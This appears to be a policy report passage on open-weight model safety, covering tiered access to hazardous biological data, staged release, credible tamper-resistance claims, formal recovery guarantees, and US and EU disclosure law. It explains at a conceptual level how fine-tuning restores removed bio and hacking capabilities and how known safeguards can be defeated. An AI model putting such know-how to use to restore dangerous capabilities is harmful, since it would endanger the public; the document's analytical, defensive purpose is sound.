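| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
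| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species and avoid detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more transmissible, more severe or harder to treat | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take out only results that have passed a check. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid them to take out the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous material, so controlling the data would also control some models. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed protecting a narrow set of biological data and leaving the rest open.

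The experiments by Maiwald and colleagues give this idea some support, because their models needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well. Retroviruses accounted for roughly three-quarters of the ability the largest model lost, but only about 3% of the viral sequences the filter removed. Their share of the loss was large partly because the test set contained many retroviruses. Still, the result suggests that restricting a small amount of data could make recovery much harder. Maiwald also co-wrote the data proposal, so the experiments and the proposal are not independent sources of support.

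Other results suggest that withholding hazardous data gives only limited protection. Fine-tuning on non-viral proteins alone restored some of the filtered model's lost ability on viral mutations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also reports that a protein model trained without hazardous sequences could often reconstruct known ones from partial information. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well viruses survive and spread. If many models can do this, controlling only the laboratory measurements would leave much of the risk in place.

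The biggest limitation of the proposed rules is that they cover only newly created data. They wouldn't have made the protein models harder to restore, because the sequences are already public, but they could make it harder to gain abilities that depend on measurements nobody has made yet. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data needed for fine-tuning would make it safer to release models openly. Their argument makes sense for those future abilities, provided other countries adopt similar rules.

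Data controls would also burden legitimate researchers. Committees that grant access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and scientists complain that the decisions are arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and public money for secure environments. These environments would be expensive because they need enough computing power to train AI models.

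*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That answers much of the objection that controls would slow a response, but someone would still have to decide that an outbreak qualifies, and delay would be most harmful in the first few weeks. Any data released during an outbreak would also stay public afterwards.

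### How much time staging buys

When one developer holds a model back, others continue to publish theirs. The time this gives defenders is therefore

useful delay = shorter of (time until the developer publishes, time until someone else publishes an equally capable model)

A developer gains no useful delay by waiting to release a model that is no better than the best open one. If the model is among the most capable closed models, the delay is useful at most until open models catch up.

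The most recent estimate of the gap in hacking ability, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, is six to seven months. It is based on GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch's index of cyber tests. AISI had estimated four to seven months for models released up to June, down from the six to ten months it measured for models from January to September 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the slightly longer October figure doesn't show that the gap is widening again.

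Estimates of the lag in general ability vary more. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers of open models may do more to prepare for public benchmarks. If so, the public figures understate how long open models take to catch up.

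AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability made in April 2026 by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When open models catch up, they may be cheaper to use. One run at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model it roughly matched.

Vetting and testing use up part of the delay. If open models need six months to catch up, and choosing and approving the first defenders takes two, those defenders have four months to find and fix flaws. Defenders also need time to install the fixes. A hospital that takes eight months to install updates would still be exposed for at least four months after an equally capable open model appeared. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack,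 before the updates had reached users.

Stages can also be too short to help defenders. Axios reported that Thinking Machines previewed Inkling-Small on 15 July 2026 and said the weights would follow after testing. The company had published them by 31 July. Sixteen days may be long enough to find a serious fault in a model, but few organisations could do much to strengthen their defences in that time.

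### What staging costs the people who wait

Defenders also lose time if they can't use the best models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

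If Papadatos is right about speed, defenders need a head start, which they can get from vetted access but not from publication. However, only the defenders who are admitted get it. Admitting large software companies first makes sense because they can fix flaws for millions of users. A small hospital running its own old software may never apply, and would benefit more from an open model or outside help.

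Vetting also lets in some dangerous applicants and rejects some honest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them mean harm, and the process catches 90% of those ten while wrongly rejecting 5% of everyone else. It would admit one dangerous applicant and reject about 500 honest ones. The developer may still catch the dangerous user on a monitored service, but if it has handed out the weights, that person can copy them. Strict vetting therefore matters most when the developer is sharing weights, while a service with good monitoring can admit more people.

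Under staged access, the developer decides who counts as trusted, which gives it a lot of power. Thinking Machines worries that without strong open models, a few laboratories will hold most of the expertise in training and running AI. According to AISI, users of a private service also can't keep their data to themselves or rely on a model that the provider can't change or withdraw. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model can also cut off a competitor or a critic. For data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines for each stage and appeals to an independent body. These measures would limit the developer's power over models too, but the developer would still hold the weights.

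Monitoring can't fully prevent distillation either. A developer can't take back answers its model has already given, so the earlier stages leak some of what publishing the model would release.

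## Which safety claims can a developer credibly make?

A developer can credibly report how a model behaves as released, and how much effort testers spent trying to restore a missing capability. With more work, it can show that even a fully restored model would add little to what is already available, or would be too weak to be dangerous. It can't credibly promise that nobody will restore the capability for less than a given sum, because testers can try only some of the possible methods, and researchers haven't found a measurement that shows the others would fail.

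### Five claims, ranked by the evidence they need

The table starts with the claim that needs the least evidence. The figures in the sample wordings are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability as shipped | Tests of the released weights, without any outside filters | "As released, and without documents to read, the model scored 27% on a biology test where guessing scores 25%." |
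| It withstood named tests up to a stated budget | Records of serious attempts by skilled people to restore the capability | "Two outside teams each spent $50,000 on fine-tuning, including data and labour. Neither brought the model level with an unfiltered twin." |
| Release adds little to what is already available | Equally thorough fine-tuning of this model and its rivals | "After equal fine-tuning, the model scored at most one point above the best open-weight model available on 1 December 2026." |
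| Fully restored, the model would still fall below a danger threshold | A restoration close to the best anyone could manage, and a threshold tied to real harm | "With the removed data put back, the model scored 18%. We had set our limit at 30% before testing." |
| Nobody can restore the capability for less than a stated sum | An argument that covers every method, including those nobody has invented yet | "Restoring the capability will cost anyone at least $1 million." |

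A developer can easily test the model as shipped but has to describe the result carefully. A score of zero may come from refusals, so the developer should count those separately from wrong answers. For most unlearned models, saying that the model "does not show" a capability is more accurate than saying that it "lacks" one, because these models regain their knowledge after a little unrelated training.

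A claim about results on named tests is more useful for models with public weights because it covers deliberate attempts to restore the capability. The claim stays true even if someone later restores the capability by another method, so a developer can safely make it, but readers can easily overestimate how much it shows.

To claim credibly that releasing a model adds little to the dangerous capabilities already available, a developer has to fine-tune rival models as thoroughly as its own. It also has to state when it made the comparison, since each new open model can change the result. According to Thinking Machines, finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient".

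Showing that a restored model falls below a danger threshold is usually harder than comparing it with other models, because the developer has to work out what a test score means in the real world. The developer also has to show that nobody else is likely to restore much more of the capability than its own testers did. A wide margin helps. If the limit is 30% and the model scores 18%, the claim can still hold even if the testers missed a good deal, but if it scores 29%, a slightly better fine-tuning run would push it over the limit.

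Wallace and colleagues made versions of both claims about OpenAI's gpt-oss. Both claims assume that someone has already restored the capability, so neither depends on removal lasting.

### Why nobody can promise a minimum price

If one team restores a removed capability for $400, restoring it costs at most $400. A failed attempt doesn't establish a minimum cost, because another team might succeed for less with better data or a method the first team didn't know.

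Many failures are better evidence than one, but still far from enough. Suppose that 20 skilled teams work independently within the same budget and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only success rates above

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

If the true success rate were 10%, and 50 similar teams tried after release, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Lowering the upper limit on the success rate from 14% to 1% would take 299 failures in a row. The calculation assumes that the people who try after release are no better than the testers and don't learn from each other.

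The price can also fall after release as chips and methods improve, and fine-tuning isn't the only way to get the capability.

Thinking Machines makes no promise of this kind and describes using data curation or later training to reduce dangerous capabilities as an active research question. A developer that wants to state a cost could say, "As of December 2026, the cheapest successful attempt we know of cost $80,000, and we know of no cheaper method." This statement describes what the developer knows, and outsiders can check and correct it.

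### What a formal guarantee would have to cover

A mathematical proof could in principle cover methods that nobody has tried. Domenic Rosati and colleagues set out what it would have to show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, from October 2026. They define

recovery time = fewest updates after which the loss on the target data is at or below a chosen level

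An update is one change to the weights, and the target data is whatever the person fine-tunes on. A guarantee is a lower bound on the recovery time, calculated from the released model.

The simplest guarantee covers one fully specified kind of modification. It states which weights change, which training algorithm changes them and how large the steps are. A stronger guarantee covers every modification in a class, so it has to hold for the fastest one:

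recovery time for a class = shortest recovery time of any modification in the class

Suppose that three fine-tuning methods restore a capability after 5,000, 800 and 40 updates. A developer whose guarantee covers only the slowest method could promise that restoring the capability takes at least 5,000 updates. If the guarantee covers all three, the developer could promise no more than 40. Covering more methods can only lower this number or leave it unchanged.

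How well a model resists tampering in a test can depend heavily on the learning rate used. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, an earlier paper from Rosati's group, reports tests of a model protected by TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. At one learning rate, 510 updates raised the model's score on WMDP biology only from 29% to 31%. At another, the score passed 60% after an average of 66 updates. A developer that had tried only the first rate could truthfully have reported that the model withstood 510 updates.

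Rosati and colleagues count only updates, so even a guarantee for a whole class would not give a price in dollars. Anyone who wanted to state one would have to add the cost of data and preparation.

### Why removing information guarantees so little

Rosati and colleagues prove that eliminating all information about the removed data from a model's weights guarantees only that recovery will take at least one update, even though someone has to put the information back. Researchers can measure what remains as mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero when the weights reveal nothing about that data.

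Their example is a model with one weight, a, that multiplies its input x. The input is always 1 or −1, and the right answer is x itself. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so it outputs 0 every time and reveals nothing about the right answer. Fine-tuning then minimizes

loss = ½ × (a − 1)²

The slope of this curve is −1 at a = 0, so one update with a step size of 1 moves a to 1, and the model gets every answer right.

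This model recovers immediately because its input already contains everything the task requires. A real filtered model has much more to learn, but its other knowledge helps it learn in a way that mutual information doesn't measure.

Another part of the argument applies to large models as well. Someone can rewrite a model's weights so that every output stays the same but later training goes faster or slower. Because this adds no information, a guarantee based only on information would have to set the same minimum recovery time for both versions, and that minimum could be no longer than the time taken by the version that recovers faster. In a single comparison on a small language model from which the researchers had removed a skill, rewriting the weights cut recovery from 280 updates to 25. The researchers suggest that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance, but their small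 re-test of the *Deep Ignorance* models can't support a claim that strong.

Two models can also contain the same information but recover at different speeds because they trained on the same examples in a different order. The researchers show this with a one-weight model that trains on one harmful example and several harmless ones. Each later harmless example shrinks the harmful example's effect on the model's answers, but one can still work out from the weight exactly what the harmful example was. With nine harmless examples and step sizes chosen for illustration (0.5 in training and 0.1 in fine-tuning), their formula gives a recovery time of 12 updates if the harmful example came last and 19 if it came first.

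### What the February 2026 limits add, and what remains open

A developer could try to make the model slow to train instead of removing information from it. Training has to take small steps where the loss curves sharply, because large steps overshoot. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* describes a way to increase this curvature without changing the model's answers. At high enough strength, the method made Llama 3.1 8B break down during fine-tuning at every learning rate tested, while scores on general tests before fine-tuning hardly changed.

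The group also proved that a broad class of such safeguards, including its own, can't stop someone who understands them. That person can make training fast again by using a larger version of the model, and squaring the strength of the safeguard only about doubles the size required.

The paper separates accidental misuse from deliberate attacks. A safeguard of this kind could support the claim that routine fine-tuning won't accidentally restore a dangerous capability. But this version slows all fine-tuning, so the developer would lose one of the main benefits of publishing weights.

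Neither paper shows that a useful guarantee is impossible. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering and unlearning can still slow recovery, and that a guarantee would also have to constrain how the model learns. It would need to limit the progress that any permitted update can make throughout fine-tuning, because a model's response to training changes as it learns. So far they have derived conditions that ensure fast recovery, whereas a guarantee needs conditions that ensure slow recovery.

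These results leave open whether a guarantee could hold against training methods that aren't affected by rewriting the weights, and whether one could be based on barriers in the loss between the released model and a restored one. They also don't affect guarantees about what a model reveals when nobody changes its weights, so a developer might still find formal support for a claim about the model as shipped.

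### What a credible report discloses

Without a formal guarantee, readers have to judge a developer's safety claim by the tests behind it. They can do that only if the developer describes the tests in enough detail.

| Item | What the developer should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Money, chip time and tokens for each attempt | A number of steps alone doesn't show how much training took place |
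| Data | Amount, source and expert time needed to collect it | Good data may cost far more than chips |
| Tester skill | Experience, independence and knowledge of the safeguard | Attackers can study a public model for years |
| Recovery criterion | The test and the score that counts as recovery, chosen in advance | The same model can recover on one test and not on another |
| Retrieval tests | Scores when the model has relevant documents or a search tool | A filtered model can use facts it never learned |
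| Failed runs | How many runs failed, and how | Publishing only selected runs can make a safeguard look stronger or weaker |
| Expiry date | When the developer will repeat the tests or withdraw the claim | Chips get cheaper and methods improve |

Testers should know how the safeguard works. Otherwise, they may fail to defeat it only because it is unfamiliar, and that protection disappears once someone publishes an explanation. A strong report would include tests by outsiders, who have less reason to want the safeguard to hold, and by the developer's own staff, who know the model better.

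Failed runs also affect the price. Suppose a team makes 41 fine-tuning runs at $200 each, and only the last one works. The team has paid $8,200, but someone who copies the successful run pays $200. A report should give both figures. If no run succeeds, readers need to know how many different methods the team tried, because 41 versions of one poor method are little better as evidence than one.

The developer can estimate part of the expiry date from the price of chips:

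cost after t years = chip cost today × (1 − yearly fall in price)^t + data and labour

If a recovery costs $40,000 in chip time and $10,000 in data and labour, and chip prices fall by 30% a year, the total will be about $24,000 after three years. But in the recovery runs that researchers have priced, chip time was already cheap, so a better method or a newly published dataset is more likely than falling chip prices to make the claim out of date. Neither follows a schedule, so the developer should also promise to review the claim whenever someone reports a cheaper recovery.

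Full disclosure would be dangerous if it amounted to instructions for restoring the capability. A developer can publish its budgets, criteria and results, but show the data and settings only to auditors or a government institute.

### What US state laws require

California, New York and Illinois don't tell developers which of these claims to make, but all three states prohibit misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

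Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks and use outside assessors. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

The same section bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers added this exception while revising the bill and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

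A developer would be taking a risk under this rule if, after a few failed attempts to restore a removed capability, it promised that restoring it would cost at least a certain amount. Even if the developer believed the promise, it would need to show that the belief was reasonable, which would be difficult because published research has found no guaranteed minimum. A dated report of the results of named tests is much easier to defend.

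A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the rule will lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Large developers must still publish the summaries, but the section doesn't specify how detailed they must be, so a cautious company could write a vague one.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar publication duties and the same rule on false statements. Under the text the Senate passed, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer can also face these penalties for breaking its own framework. If it had promised to run fine-tuning tests before every open-weight release, skipping those tests for one release could be a violation. The risk of a penalty makes such a promise more credible,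 but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and apply most of these duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model with 500 billion parameters would need about 33 trillion training tokens to pass the compute threshold. A small company that restored a capability and published the result would have few duties under either law.

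Both laws define deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, which covers publishing weights. The developer must publish its report before or at release. If it waits until release day, outsiders can't point out a weak test before the release becomes irreversible.

The two laws also exclude risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). A developer can therefore cite public textbooks and papers to claim this exclusion, but not a rival's open-weight model. This limits developers, who usually compare their model with other open models to support the claim that releasing it adds little risk. The comparison might still help them argue that their model wouldn't contribute materially to a disaster, which is a separate part of the definition.

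### The Illinois audits

Illinois requires independent audits, which California and New York don't, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

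The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and reporting rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact details for reasons such as public safety, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. A developer could therefore withhold a dangerous dataset while still disclosing that it had used one.

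The audit covers the section that bans false statements, so an auditor should examine whether the developer's claims about recovery are misleading. But the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat the tests. A developer whose framework called only for tests of the model as shipped could follow it and pass the audit, even if someone could restore the dangerous capability for a few dollars. An annual audit may also take place months after the developer publishes the weights.

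TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The objection has some merit for recovery tests, because their results depend heavily on what counts as recovery. A shared list of disclosures would at least let auditors check whether the developer chose its criterion in advance and reported its failed runs.

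### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Someone who modifies the model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this requires a modification that uses more than one third of the original training compute, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

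Restoring the largest filtered protein model took at most 0.42% of its pretraining compute, far below the EU threshold of one third. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, one third would cost about $11 million at the chip price Maiwald and colleagues assumed, while 0.42% would cost about $140,000. Large language models may need a very different share, but it would have to be about 80 times higher to reach the threshold.

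According to Freshfields, if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP. Even this lower threshold is slightly more than the compute needed to pretrain one of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

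A company could therefore restore a dangerous capability, publish the new weights and normally not become a provider. If it did become one, it would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. The Commission chose a high threshold to avoid burdening the many businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, and the threshold suits that aim. But a compute threshold is a poor way to detect restoration, because a little training can have a large effect on risk.

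The guidelines leave some room for a different answer. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that this requires a case-by-case assessment. Restoring a model's ability to help with biological weapons could plausibly qualify, although the Commission's FAQ mentions only the compute threshold. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

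For now, the original developer has most of the responsibility under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has systemic risk, and its provider must test it adversarially and reduce the risks, even if the weights are public. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A developer could pass ordinary adversarial tests by showing that the model resists hostile prompts. Tests of an open-weight model would also need to include fine-tuning, because the people who later fine-tune it will rarely have to test it themselves.
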